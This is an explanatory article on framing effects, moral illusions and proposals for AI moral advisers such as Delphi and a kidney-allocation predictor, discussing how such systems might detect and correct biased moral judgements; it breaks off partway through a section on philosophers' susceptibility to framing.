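# Bias-aware moral reasoning in AI: telling moral judgement from moral illusion

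## What is a moral illusion?

Bias-aware moral reasoning is the practice of checking whether a moral judgement reflects the case itself or only the way the case was presented, and trying to correct the judgement if the presentation distorted it. Psychologists have collected evidence of such distortions in people since about 1980, and researchers have since found similar shifts in the answers of AI systems. Some philosophers and computer scientists want to build AI advisers that would detect these distortions and help people correct them. Such an adviser would have to tell distorted judgements from sound ones, which is harder in ethics than in most subjects.

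### The disease problem

The standard example comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, in which the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave students a question in class. The students were asked to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes to fight it. One group of 152 chose between programmes A and B, and another group of 155 chose between C and D.

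| Programme | Wording | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 200 people will be saved | 72% |
| B | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that none are | 28% |
| C | 400 people will die | 22% |
| D | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die | 78% |

A and C are the same programme, because if 200 of the 600 live, the other 400 die. B and D are the same gamble. A one-in-three chance of saving 600 people gives 200 expected survivors (1/3 × 600), the same number who live under A. Yet 72 percent of the students given one wording chose the sure option, compared with 22 percent of those given the other. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of these students would have chosen differently given the other wording. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

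In their explanation, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which the wording sets. Talk of saving lives suggests a starting point where all 600 people die and each survivor is a gain, while talk of deaths suggests one where nobody dies and each death is a loss. Feelings about both gains and losses grow more slowly than the number of lives. Saving 200 people therefore feels more than a third as good as saving 600, which makes the sure thing attractive, while losing 400 feels more than two-thirds as bad as losing 600, which makes the gamble attractive. A person could defend either attitude to risk, but holding both towards the same decision breaks a requirement that Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, call invariance, which is that preferences between options should not depend on how someone describes them. A framing effect is a change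 of judgement that comes from the description or order of cases while the facts stay the same.

The two framings may not convey the same facts, though. David Mandel, another psychologist, suspected that readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make A better than C. Joe and Leif (2013), in *Exactly*, a post on the psychology blog Data Colada, reran the problem with more precise wording, and the effect survived. The descriptions are also incomplete, since A leaves out the 400 who die and C leaves out the 200 who live. DeKay and Dou found in 2024 that such mismatches produce part of the effect. FORRT's *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions in Gains*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a 2026 follow-up by DeKay with 1,697 participants. A framing effect persisted among the 477 who chose between fully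 described options. So the reversal is real, but the original fifty-point gap probably overstates the effect of framing alone.

### Intuitions, shortcuts and errors

A moral intuition is a moral verdict that seems right to someone who has not worked it out from other beliefs. For example, most people need no argument to see that it is unjust to punish someone for another person's crime. A heuristic is a mental shortcut that replaces a hard question with an easier one. Someone who does not know whether suicide or homicide kills more people may guess based on which kind of death comes to mind more easily. Heuristics often work, but when they fail, they tend to err in a predictable direction, and this tendency is called a bias.

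A moral bias is a systematic tendency to reach mistaken moral judgements, which makes it different from random error. A bathroom scale has a bias if it reads two kilos heavy every morning, and random error if its readings scatter above and below the true weight. Averaging many readings evens out the scatter but leaves the two-kilo error. An owner who doesn't know the true weight can still discover the scatter by stepping on the scale ten times, but needs a more trusted scale to detect the constant error. Similarly, someone who is a little harsher or milder from one day to the next, for no reason, shows random error. Someone who always finds excuses for friends may have a bias or a defensible view about loyalty, and measuring their judgements repeatedly can't settle which.

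A moral illusion is a mistaken moral intuition that keeps seeming right. This persistence distinguishes it from an ordinary error, such as a wrong total, which a person drops on seeing the right one. When Kahneman and Tversky confronted people with their conflicting answers to two versions of the disease problem, the respondents were puzzled and wanted to be consistent. Yet after rereading both versions, they still wanted the sure option in one and the gamble in the other. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that framing effects "resemble perceptual illusions more than computational errors".

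### Rules of thumb that misfire

In 2005 the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein extended this research from questions of fact to questions of right and wrong. He proposed that much moral, political and legal judgement relies on heuristics, simple rules such as not lying or not knowingly causing a death. These rules give good answers in the situations that shaped them, but people go wrong when they treat a rule as a free-standing principle and apply it where the reason for it no longer holds. The rule still feels obvious there, and anyone who doesn't follow it seems callous.

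One of Sunstein's examples is an experiment by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff, in which people chose between two equally priced cars. In a serious accident, drivers of the first car had a 2 percent chance of dying. Drivers of the second had a 1 percent chance of dying from the crash, plus a 0.01 percent chance of being killed by the air bag. More than two-thirds chose the first car, although its risk was nearly twice as high. When people were given only the total risks, 2 percent and 1.01 percent, they chose the lower one, so the arithmetic had not confused them. Sunstein argues that they were following a rule against rewarding betrayals of trust. That rule makes good sense for a security guard who steals from an employer, but an air bag cannot be disloyal, so the sensible question is whether it makes the driver safer on balance.

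Sunstein admitted that the choice might express a taste more than a moral judgement, since these people were buying for themselves, and suggested repeating the experiment with purchases for friends or family. Nearly everyone who buys a safety device wants to stay alive, so the death rates can show that they chose badly. People in a moral dispute seldom share an aim like that. A utilitarian, who holds that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, may say that ordinary morality is a set of shortcuts to well-being. An opponent can reply that utilitarianism is the shortcut, because maximising well-being usually gives the right answer but occasionally gives an appalling one. Sunstein saw that neither side would embarrass the other with such arguments.

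Sunstein therefore looked for a standard that people with different moral views could share. He thought some examples, such as framing, required no contestable moral theory. For others he relied on what he called weak consequentialism, the view that the social consequences of laws matter, along with rights and other considerations. Few people would reject this view, but it is still a moral claim. It also leaves open how much weight consequences should have, which is what people disagree about when following a rule would have worse consequences than breaking it.

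### What could serve as the ruler?

Writers on moral illusions rely heavily on a comparison with sight, usually citing the figure that the German psychiatrist Franz Carl Müller-Lyer published in 1889. It shows two horizontal lines, one with arrowheads pointing outwards and the other with arrowheads pointing inwards. The line with outward-pointing heads looks shorter, but Illusions Index's *Müller-Lyer Illusion* confirms that the two are the same length. The lines still look unequal after being measured with a ruler, yet people accept the measurement over their impression.

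Tversky and Kahneman used a different and more careful visual comparison. A traveller notices that one mountain peak looks taller than its neighbour from the valley but shorter from the pass. At least one of these impressions must be wrong, and the traveller can know this without knowing the height of either peak. A person who prefers A to B and D to C is in much the same position. A surveyor could settle which peak is taller, but Tversky and Kahneman pointed out that choices lack an objective standard of this sort. They added that, in the disease problem, it is not obvious which of the two preferences a person should give up.

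They later considered translating every version of a problem into one common form before judging it, a procedure that might stand in for the surveyor. For the disease problem, somebody would have to choose whether to count all deaths in the country, deaths from disease, or only deaths from this disease, and that choice may affect the verdict. Their more modest practical advice was to describe an important decision in several ways and see whether the preference holds. This reveals unstable judgements but does not repair them.

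The philosopher Stijn Bruers defines an illusion as a stubborn intuition that clashes with a coherent set of stronger ones. Bruers (2015), *Op zoek naar morele illusies* (Dutch for "looking for moral illusions"), starts with the optical illusion in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. Measuring the lines assumes that a ruler keeps its length when moved, and covering the arrowheads assumes that nearby marks do not alter a line's length. Bruers holds that people cannot prove either principle from anything more basic. They accept both because the principles are strongly intuitive and agree with each other, while the impression of unequal lines conflicts with them. One could invent a geometry in which the lines really do differ, but it would be contrived. The definition also applies to ethics, without any need for moral facts to measure. Bruers credits the original idea to the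 philosopher W. D. Ross, who wrote in 1930 that ethics should reject a conviction when it conflicts with others that stand up better to reflection.

Bruers then applies the method to two much-discussed cases in which a runaway tram is heading for five people. In one, a bystander can pull a switch that sends the tram onto a side loop, where a heavy person's body will stop it. In the other, the bystander can stop the tram only by pushing the heavy person off a bridge into its path. In a study that Bruers cites, about half of the respondents allowed the switch and only a tenth allowed the push. Bruers argues that this difference is an illusion, because the victim has the same rights in both cases, just as the ruler has the same length beside both lines. Removing the tracks and the bridge, like covering the arrowheads, leaves only a tram and a person on a collision course. It seems arbitrary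 whether the tram moves to the person or the person to the tram.

The argument is ingenious, but it depends mostly on the erasing. Someone who thinks it matters morally whether one lays hands on a person will not agree that the bridge is mere background, and Bruers concedes that the step rests on an intuition about what is relevant. Mizrahi, in *Does the Method of Cases Rest on a Mistake?*, also argues that using contrived cases to draw out intuitions is like using illusions to draw out visual judgements, because people judge under bad conditions in both. If that is right, verdicts about trams are weak evidence for either side.

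Calling a moral intuition an illusion raises the circularity problem. It requires a standard that shows the intuition is mistaken, but the standards available in ethics are largely other moral judgements, which bias may also have shaped. Deciding which of those judgements to trust already involves a view about what is right. That view may need checking too, so there is no obvious place to stop.

### Three suspected biases, and language models

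Some charges of moral illusion rest on more moral assumptions than others. We suspect framing when a judgement seems to have changed because the wording or the order of the cases changed. That charge needs little more than the premise that identical cases deserve identical answers. We suspect probability neglect when someone seems to have judged a risk by how terrible the outcome would be and given little weight to how likely it was. We suspect bias in judgements of fairness when someone seems to have treated people differently because of a feature that should not have counted, such as their group or their closeness to the judge. These two charges require some view of how much a small chance or a personal tie ought to count.

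All three suspicions apply to AI systems as well as to people. The systems in question are mostly language models, which are computer programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A model's behaviour depends on a very large set of internal numbers, which a training procedure adjusts until the model's predictions closely fit an enormous quantity of writing. When someone asks a moral question, the model generates a reply that is likely given the question's wording and its training, rather than looking up a stored verdict, so a change of wording can sometimes change the reply.

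Fine-tuning is a further, smaller round of training. Developers choose examples of good answers, or ask people to rate the model's answers, and adjust the model's numbers again to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. In prompting, by contrast, a user or developer adds instructions to the text the model receives without changing the numbers. Fine-tuning can make a model more consistent or more careful, but it also passes on the judgement of whoever chose the examples or rated the answers. For example, if raters prefer the sure option whenever a question mentions lives saved, the model will learn to choose it too.

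## How would an artificial moral adviser remove bias?

Each proposed artificial moral adviser uses a standard to tell when a judgement has gone wrong. Depending on the design, that standard comes from the user, a survey, experts or a crowd of strangers.

### An ideal observer that takes instructions

Some of these proposals go back to the philosopher Roderick Firth, who in 1952 explained moral statements as statements about how an ideal observer would react. An ideal observer is an imagined judge so well informed, impartial, calm and consistent that the judge's verdicts can serve as a standard. Critics objected that no human being fits the description. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, replied that software could help people come closer to it, and they adapted Firth's six conditions for a machine.

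| Firth's condition | The artificial adviser |
|---|---|
| Omniscient: knows every non-moral fact | Gathers only the facts that the user's values make relevant |
| Omnipercipient: can picture and use all those facts at once | Handles far more information than a person can, but again only the relevant part |
| Disinterested: favours no particular person or thing as such | The same, unless the user instructs it otherwise |
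| Dispassionate: has no emotions that sway it | The same, though it may advise the user on which emotions suit a situation |
| Consistent | Gives the same advice whenever the values, the relevant facts and the request are the same |
| Normal, like an average person, in all other respects | Software is not a person, so the user and the adviser meet this condition together |

Firth's observer has to know everything because selecting the relevant facts would already require a view of morality, which is what Firth wanted to define. A practical adviser cannot collect every fact, so Giubilini and Savulescu let the user decide which ones count. Users can enter their values directly, answer questions from which the software works out their rules, or pick a version that experts have set up for, say, Catholics or utilitarians. The adviser then gathers information, estimates what each option would lead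 to, and ranks the options by how well they fit the user's values. For someone who cares about animals, it would recommend a restaurant that avoids factory-farmed meat, even if another restaurant had a more attractive sign. What the adviser says a user ought to do is always implicitly conditional on the user's principles.

In this design, an error is a gap between a person's choices and their own principles. Giubilini and Savulescu give the example of military quarantines in the 1990s, which followed outbreaks of plague in India and Zaire. Governments did not do the same for HIV, tuberculosis or malaria, although these diseases made more people ill and killed more. They suggest that people react more strongly to rare disasters than to frequent small losses, and an adviser with the figures could correct for that. But part of the difference may have had a good reason. Mosquitoes spread malaria,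 for example, so confining patients would be an odd way to fight it. An adviser would need to account for such reasons before it reported a bias. It might also use sensors to monitor the user's body. If they detected low blood sugar, which a study of married couples linked to aggression, the adviser could suggest postponing an argument.

A prejudice is harder to deal with when the user holds it as a principle. Giubilini and Savulescu count disgust at gay sex as a distortion, since the feeling need not track anything morally relevant, but they note that some people regard disgust as a moral reason in itself. Without safeguards, the adviser would faithfully apply that view if a user entered it. They therefore want a panel of moral experts to build in filters that would rule out, for example, advice to kill or steal. They defend the filters on practical and political grounds, as the kind of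 limit that liberal societies already set for people who disagree about ethics. Within the limits the experts set, the user decides what counts as a mistake.

Users would also have trouble checking the results, because they would judge the advice by the same values they had put in. Giubilini and Savulescu admit this and call it the bootstrapping problem. They hope the advice will sometimes shock users. A user who has asked for utilitarian advice might learn that it means giving half of their income to charity. The user could accept the duty, settle for giving a third, or decide that utilitarianism asks too much. Philosophers call the end point of such adjustments reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's principles and particular judgements fit together. The adviser reveals the conflict, but its calculation cannot show whether it arises because the principle is too demanding or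 because the user is too fond of money.

### Who gets the kidney?

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, start with a narrower task. They want software that predicts what a particular transplant surgeon would decide if well informed, clear-headed and unbiased. The surgeon had told them about a phone call at three in the morning, after a car crash had killed a donor. The surgeon had a few minutes to choose which patient would receive the kidney, with no time to read the charts and presumably with favourites among the patients. They compare their idea to US Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall's argument in the 1970s that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it.

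Their method, much of which was still a plan in 2021, runs as follows:

1. Researchers ask the public, doctors and hospital administrators which features of a patient should influence who gets a kidney, and which should not.
2. The researchers edit the answers. They merge duplicates, clear up vague wording and add features that ethicists have thought important.
3. New participants check the edited list. This produces one list of features that people consider relevant, one of features they consider irrelevant, and one of features they disagree about.
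4. Participants choose between pairs of patients whose features pull in different directions. They may also flip a coin, which suggests that they see no important difference.
5. A machine-learning program works out which features drove each person's choices and how the features interacted. The researchers test it on choices that it has not seen.
6. The researchers adjust its predictions for ignorance, confusion and bias.

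To correct for ignorance, the researchers would give participants different amounts of information and measure how their choices shift. To detect confusion, they would vary the number of features in which the patients differ, from three to six to nine. If a feature strongly affects choices only when the patients differ in many ways, the participant may have lost track. But the feature may also matter more when combined with others, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg concede that these explanations are hard to tell apart. For framing effects, they suggest predicting what people would say if they had seen both wordings. This may not always yield a single answer, since people who saw both versions of Kahneman and Tversky's disease problem still felt drawn to conflicting choices.

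Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg call a judgement biased if it results from a cognitive bias or from a feature that should not affect it. The difficulty is deciding which features those are, and they rely on the survey to do so. In their early results, the vast majority of participants wanted to exclude race, gender, sexual orientation, religion, political beliefs, wealth and reliance on government assistance. Almost everyone wanted to count urgency, waiting time, the chance of success and life expectancy. Participants disagreed about whether to count mental health, criminal records and dependants.

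Here is how the method might handle two invented patients.

| Feature | Patient A | Patient B | What happens to it | On whose authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected years of life after the transplant | 25 | 15 | Counts | Almost everyone in the survey |
| Years on the waiting list | 2 | 5 | Counts | Almost everyone in the survey |
| Race | Black | White | Hidden, but kept on file for a later check | A large majority in the survey |
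| Wealth | Poor | Rich | Hidden | A large majority in the survey |
| Postal code | Poor district | Rich district | Struck out, because it hints at race and wealth | The researchers |
| Young children | 2 | None | Disputed | Nobody yet |

Suppose the surgeon's earlier choices fit a simple rule, with one point for every five years of expected life and one for every year of waiting. Patient A scores 25/5 + 2 = 7 and patient B scores 15/5 + 5 = 8, so the software predicts that the surgeon would choose B. Now suppose the earlier choices also gave one point for each young child. Patient A rises to 9 and gets the kidney. (A real model would be messier. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg expect features to interact, so that children might count for little if the patient had abused them.)

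The result now depends on the disputed feature. If the researchers exclude the children, they treat the surgeon's concern for them as a bias, whereas including the children treats that concern as one of the surgeon's values. The surgeon's record of choices is the same either way, so it cannot show which treatment is right, and the people surveyed were divided.

Hiding a feature does not always remove its influence, as the postal code example shows. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would therefore keep race on file so that they could compare how likely Black and white patients are to get a kidney when their other features are equal, and correct the software if the chances differ. The result depends on which other features the researchers hold equal. Some patients have spent less time on the waiting list only because they had worse doctors and were diagnosed later. If the researchers compare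 only people with equal waits, they will miss that disadvantage.

The surgeon gets the prediction as a second opinion. If it matches the surgeon's own choice, the surgeon can be more confident. If it differs, the surgeon has a reason to reconsider or to call the ethics committee, but still makes the decision.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say that they impose no outside standard, because most people already agree that ignorance, confusion and bias spoil a judgement. But people who agree that bias is bad may still disagree about what bias is. If a surgeon sincerely thought that reliance on government assistance should count, the adviser would still leave it out because other people had voted against it. Most readers will be glad of that, but a majority could also vote to include a prejudice. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg accept that no survey can show which features really ought to matter.

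### An adviser that asks questions

Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, think that Giubilini and Savulescu give the user too little to do. After choosing values, the user only accepts or rejects the advice, and has little reason to question those values. Lara and Deckers would start without a list of values from either the designer or the user. The user proposes a judgement, the system questions it, and the user makes the final decision. The approach is modelled on Socrates, who in Plato's dialogues tests other people's beliefs and says he is only helping them work out their own.

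The system would take in the user's judgement and reasons, along with material on science, language, logic and ethics, and readings from sensors. It would have six jobs:

- check the user's factual claims against the evidence;
- point out words with several meanings;
- look for faulty inferences and contradictions;
- compare the judgement with debates in ethics and with common opinion;
- warn the user about conditions that impair judgement, such as hunger, noise or lack of sleep;
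- advise on how to carry out the decision.

The adviser mostly asks questions. If a surgeon said that younger patients should always come first, it might ask whether this would still hold for an older patient with longer to live. It might also mention that the surgeon had slept for only three hours. The surgeon could then revise the rule, defend it, or rest before deciding.

An assistant needs some standard for choosing what to ask about, though questions about facts and contradictions need the least. Lara and Deckers argue that logic alone cannot show that consistency is good, because someone who denies this makes no logical mistake. They call the belief that consistency is good a value judgement, and doubt that a computer could make it unless a programmer had put it in. By their account, then, an assistant that objects to contradictions relies on at least one value. This value is fairly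 harmless, because consistency is a formal constraint that favours no particular verdict. The user can restore consistency by giving up either of the conflicting judgements.

Suppose a user defends one act because it makes everyone happier, and another because it respects a person whatever the effect on happiness. Lara and Deckers also want the system to ask for a further principle that reconciles the two reasons. Some moral philosophers think no such principle exists. W. D. Ross, for example, listed seven basic duties, including keeping promises and not harming others, and held that any of them may sometimes override another. A follower of Ross would think the system was reporting a fault where there was none.

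The comparison with common opinion is also less neutral than it looks. One of the sample questions is "Do you know that this is not a common value?" In a slaveholding society, the system would have put this question to opponents of slavery but not to its defenders. Lara and Deckers say that the system should not favour common sense, only make users think harder when they depart from it, but that still puts an extra burden on dissenters. They also want ethicists to help the system handle concepts such as "death" and "person", which they recognise as partly moral, so the system relies on experts here too.

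Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, defend the Socratic design. They distinguish authority machines, whose users take the advice on trust, from inspiration machines, which prompt users to work out the answer for themselves. Yet they point out that a question can make the expected answer obvious, as in "Are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" Conversely, a flat statement can be useful if the user treats it as something to argue with. How people use the machine therefore matters most, and a bias in its questions could be harder to notice than a bias in its advice.

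Lara (2021) developed the idea in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, arguing that AI can be better than human teachers at improving people morally only if it strengthens their ability to decide for themselves. Whether such advisers improve anyone's judgement is an empirical question. Landes and colleagues also describe iSAGE, a 2024 proposal from Giubilini and others for a language model fine-tuned to act as a person's "digital ethical twin". It would learn from the person's past decisions and stated views, and show them how their choices fit their values. This would help people who drift from their principles without noticing. But if the person had a lifelong prejudice, the twin would learn from that too.

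### Learning from a million verdicts

Delphi used a crowdsourced standard. The Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, released it on 14 October 2021 as a paper and a public website. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) reports that social media users began posting Delphi's answers almost immediately.

*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi, a language model trained on 1.7 million moral judgements of everyday situations, mostly from educated white Americans doing paid online tasks. A user typed in a short description and received a short verdict. Killing a bear was wrong, killing a bear to save a child was okay, and killing a bear to please a child was wrong. The researchers tested Delphi on examples held out of training and counted any departure from the crowd workers' judgements as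 an error. Delphi matched those judgements 92.8 percent of the time, while general-purpose models of the period, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, matched them between 60.2 and 79.5 percent of the time without examples to guide them.

Jiang and colleagues started from examples because a large collection of other people's judgements leaves less room for the researchers' own views than choosing moral principles to program into a machine. They found a precedent in the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to look for patterns in many people's judgements of particular cases.

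Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, objected that an average judgement is not necessarily a correct one. They recalled a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox, and the average guess came very close. The ox could be weighed to check that guess, but there is no comparable way to check a moral judgement. Averaging moral judgements leaves a shared prejudice in place, just as averaging repeated readings leaves a bathroom scale's two-kilo error. Talat and colleagues gave the example of hostility to Roma people, which is widespread in Europe and in some areas the majority view. A system trained on judgements from those areas could learn the hostility and would score better for reproducing it.

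They also rejected the defence that Delphi merely described what people think. In their view, a system that responds "It's wrong" is telling people what to do, whatever its makers intended. The website warned users not to treat the answers as advice, and Jiang and colleagues did not endorse every judgement in their collection, but the wording of the answers undermined these disclaimers. If Delphi had reported that 80 percent of a particular group of Americans would call an act rude, nobody would have mistaken this for a moral ruling. The answer "It's rude" leaves out the group and the percentage. Including them would meet this part of the objection, but it would leave any shared prejudice uncorrected.

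By 2025 Delphi's makers had largely accepted that crowdsourced moral judgements are not enough. Jiang and colleagues tested the system for prejudice by combining 38 statements of rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 kinds of people, which produced 8,094 sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers contradicted 1.3 percent of them, most often those about poor or homeless people or people from regions in conflict. The figure fell to 0.2 percent when the sentences said that people *should* have the right. Some of the original disagreements may therefore have reflected how the world treats people rather than a judgement about how it should treat them.

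Jiang and colleagues counted every disagreement as bias, on the assumption that everyone should have all of these rights. Few readers would dispute that assumption, but it is a substantive moral premise, and the researchers supplied it themselves. If they had taken it from Delphi's training data, they would have had no means of finding fault with those data.

They then tried two repairs. For Delphi+, they collected new judgements on questions that the public version had answered badly, many of them about social justice, and used these for further training. The share of disagreements fell from 1.3 to 0.7 percent. Crowd workers still supplied the verdicts, but the researchers decided where more were needed. Delphi-Hybrid splits a description such as "mass genocide in order to achieve a greater good" into parts and collects Delphi's verdict on each. It adds verdicts from ten moral rules based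 on the work of the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as a rule against killing, then searches for the combination of verdicts that leaves the fewest contradictions. Rawls had made a similar change to his own method after he came to think that moral principles and judgements must correct each other.

### Grading an adviser without an answer key

Even after Delphi, most researchers still tested language models against a set of right answers. *Beyond Verdicts*, a paper by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar for a major AI conference in 2026, surveyed 69 studies of the moral competence of language models from 2020 to 2025. Of these, 52 compared the models' judgements with a reference answer, usually from crowd workers or experts. Only 28 checked whether models were consistent across similar or repeated questions, and 10 checked whether their verdicts were reasonable.

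Snoswell and colleagues think that most hard moral questions have no answer key, because reasonable people disagree about them. Taking a vote does not solve the problem, since different ways of combining people's views give different results, and the combined view may contradict itself. They cite work by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit on this point. Here is an example with three doctors, who are discussing a patient who used to drink heavily:

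| | Did drinking cause the disease? | Should a self-inflicted disease lower a patient's priority? | Should this patient have lower priority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Doctor 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Doctor 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each doctor's answers are consistent, but the majority answers contradict one another. Most of the doctors think the patient caused the disease, and most think that causing one's own disease should lower a patient's priority, yet most would not lower this patient's priority. A system that learned the majority answer to each question would learn a contradiction that none of the doctors believes.

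Snoswell and colleagues would look for the qualities that people in a diverse society expect of each other, rather than for a right answer. A reasonable adviser avoids clearly unacceptable verdicts, gives adequate reasons, treats morally similar situations alike, and makes only mistakes that a reasonable person might make. People who disagree with such an adviser can still predict what it will do and work with it.

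Snoswell and colleagues would also change what goes into the test. Nearly all of the studies used tidy scenarios in which someone had already picked out the morally important details, which leaves the model with the easiest part of the job. The new tests would give models long, messy records of the kind that someone acting in the world would have. Evaluators would check whether the model notices what matters, asks for missing information and reasons well at each step. Developers could use the resulting assessment of the adviser in further training, but it would not include a corrected verdict.

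The demand for reasons matters especially for bias. None of the 69 studies tested whether the reasons a model gave had produced its verdict. A model could recommend patient B and cite the longer wait when the postal code had decided the outcome. An evaluator who read only the explanation would not notice the bias.

This approach still needs someone to decide which situations are morally similar. When two descriptions state the same facts, as the two versions of the disease problem are supposed to, we need only assume that identical cases deserve identical answers. But pulling a switch and pushing a man off a bridge are different acts, and Bruers and his opponents disagree about whether the difference matters. Checking for consistency also cannot expose a constant bias, such as favouring parents in every kidney allocation.

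Someone must also decide which verdicts are unacceptable. That is easy if an adviser ranks patients by race, but much harder for the two young children in the kidney example, because reasonable people disagree about how much they should count. An adviser that counted the children and one that ignored them could both pass the test, even though they would give the kidney to different patients.

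## What does it show when rewording changes a moral judgement?

Suppose someone calls an act right under one description and wrong under another. If both descriptions present the same case and only one verdict on it is correct, at least one of the two answers must be mistaken, as with Tversky and Kahneman's traveller and the two mountain peaks. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) point out in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* that this follows "even if we do not know which one" is wrong.

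### How much error a contradiction proves

Suppose 100 people each judge the same act twice, under two different descriptions, and answer "right" or "wrong" each time. Let f be the fraction whose two answers differ. Each person in this group is mistaken exactly once, because they gave both possible answers and only one is correct. Everyone else is either correct both times or mistaken both times.

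In the best case, everyone who answers consistently is right. The only errors then come from people who flip, and half of their answers are wrong, so the average error rate is f/2. In the worst case, everyone who answers consistently is wrong both times, which adds 1 − f to the error rate. The total is f/2 + (1 − f), or 1 − f/2. The true rate must lie somewhere between these limits:

f/2 ≤ average error rate ≤ 1 − f/2

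| Fraction who flip (f) | Lowest possible error rate | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 90% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

If f is 0.2, 20 of the 100 people flip, and each of them gives one wrong answer out of two. The other 80 give anywhere from 0 to 160 wrong answers, so between 20 and 180 of the 200 answers are wrong. If f is 0, nobody contradicts themselves, but the error rate could still be anything, because people can be consistently wrong, for example by approving of slavery however it is described.

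Making people more consistent can make them less accurate. Suppose the 80 consistent people are right, and an adviser persuades the other 20 to stick to one answer. If they settle on the wrong one, f falls from 0.2 to 0, but the error rate rises from 10 to 20 percent.

The first of the calculation's two assumptions is that the descriptions are morally equivalent, but small changes of wording can alter the question. In *Wording effects in moral judgments*, an experiment with 15 short stories, people were more willing to call an act "wrong" or "inappropriate" than "forbidden" or "blameworthy". They need not have contradicted themselves, since an act can be wrong without anyone having forbidden it. Switching the person in the story from "Jim" to "you" is harder to classify. Some experimenters treat it as mere framing, but Demaree-Cotton (2014) disagrees in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions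 Unreliable?*, because readers know far more about their own motives and abilities than about Jim's.

The second assumption is that exactly one of the two answers is correct. If both programmes in the disease problem are morally acceptable, people who choose differently after a rewording are swayed by the wording but have not made a moral mistake. If there is a third possible answer, such as "neither right nor wrong", a person could give two different answers that are both wrong. The upper limit on the error rate would then be 100 percent whatever the value of f, while the lower limit would stay at f/2.

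### Wording, order and the way of asking

In *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) gave people dilemmas in which one group or another would die. Half of the participants read versions worded in terms of killing, and half read versions with the same outcomes worded in terms of saving. The wording strongly influenced their answers. For example, more people agreed to divert a runaway trolley when the text mentioned saving the five people on the main track than when it mentioned killing the one on the side track. A second experiment changed the order of the dilemmas, which affected answers in a series that used a single kind of dilemma but had no major effect in two other series.

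McDonald and colleagues combined 146 experiments on positive and negative wording, with 49,564 participants. In experiments that gave each wording to a different group, the average effect was d = 0.50, meaning that the groups' average answers differed by half the typical spread of answers within a group. For a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, an effect of this size means that roughly 40 percent agree under one wording and 60 percent under the other.

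That average is probably too high. Small studies with weak effects were scarce in the published record, and many results fell right at the conventional threshold for statistical significance, as one would expect if journals and researchers had favoured positive findings. McDonald and colleagues used a standard method to fill in 93 apparently missing results, which reduced the effect to d = 0.22. On an evenly split question, that is closer to 45 against 55 percent. A ten-point gap between groups means that at least one person in ten would have answered differently under the other wording. The average error rate is therefore at least 5 percent, if the two assumptions hold.

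Most of the evidence comes from one scenario and its variants. Of 243 effects that McDonald and colleagues compared by scenario, 116 used the original disease problem and another 91 used a modified version, with a different number of lives or a different catastrophe. The framing effect was somewhat weaker outside the original problem (0.46 against 0.55). According to The Experimental Philosophy Blog, framing research still looks solid, while studies of priming, which claimed that barely noticeable cues influence people's judgements, have had spectacular failures to replicate.

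Judgements also depend on whether people see cases separately or together. *Moral preference reversals* covers six studies in which 719 participants judged directly killing one person to save many and indirectly killing one person to save a few. People who rated the acts separately rated the direct killing worse, but the ranking reversed when people judged the acts side by side. The reversal alone doesn't show which ranking is right. Someone could argue for trusting the side-by-side ranking because it lets people compare how many lives each act saves. Someone who thinks that numbers matter less than the manner of killing could reply that the comparison makes the numbers too prominent.

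Experiments that give each wording to a different group cannot measure how often rewording changes a person's judgement, because each person answers only once. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, therefore had the same people answer both versions for four types of framing. They concluded that the results strengthened the case that some moral judgements are unreliable.

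Such experiments need a comparison group, because people also change their answers when the question stays the same. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, then gave them the same dilemmas about a week later with only the characters' names changed. On average, 14 percent of answers crossed from one side of the scale to the other, ranging from 8 to 20 percent across the dilemmas. So if 20 percent of answers flipped between two wordings, an experimenter could not attribute all of those flips to the wording. But the error bound applies to flips from any cause, so a reversal rate of 14 percent implies an average error rate of at least 7 percent.

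### Do moral philosophers do better?

If training protected people from framing, moral philosophers should be the most likely to benefit, since they spend their careers on moral cases. In 2012 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman found that the order of cases swayed philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's. For their 2015 follow-up, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of the participants to think about arguments on both sides and about other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. This half took nearly twice as long as the others.

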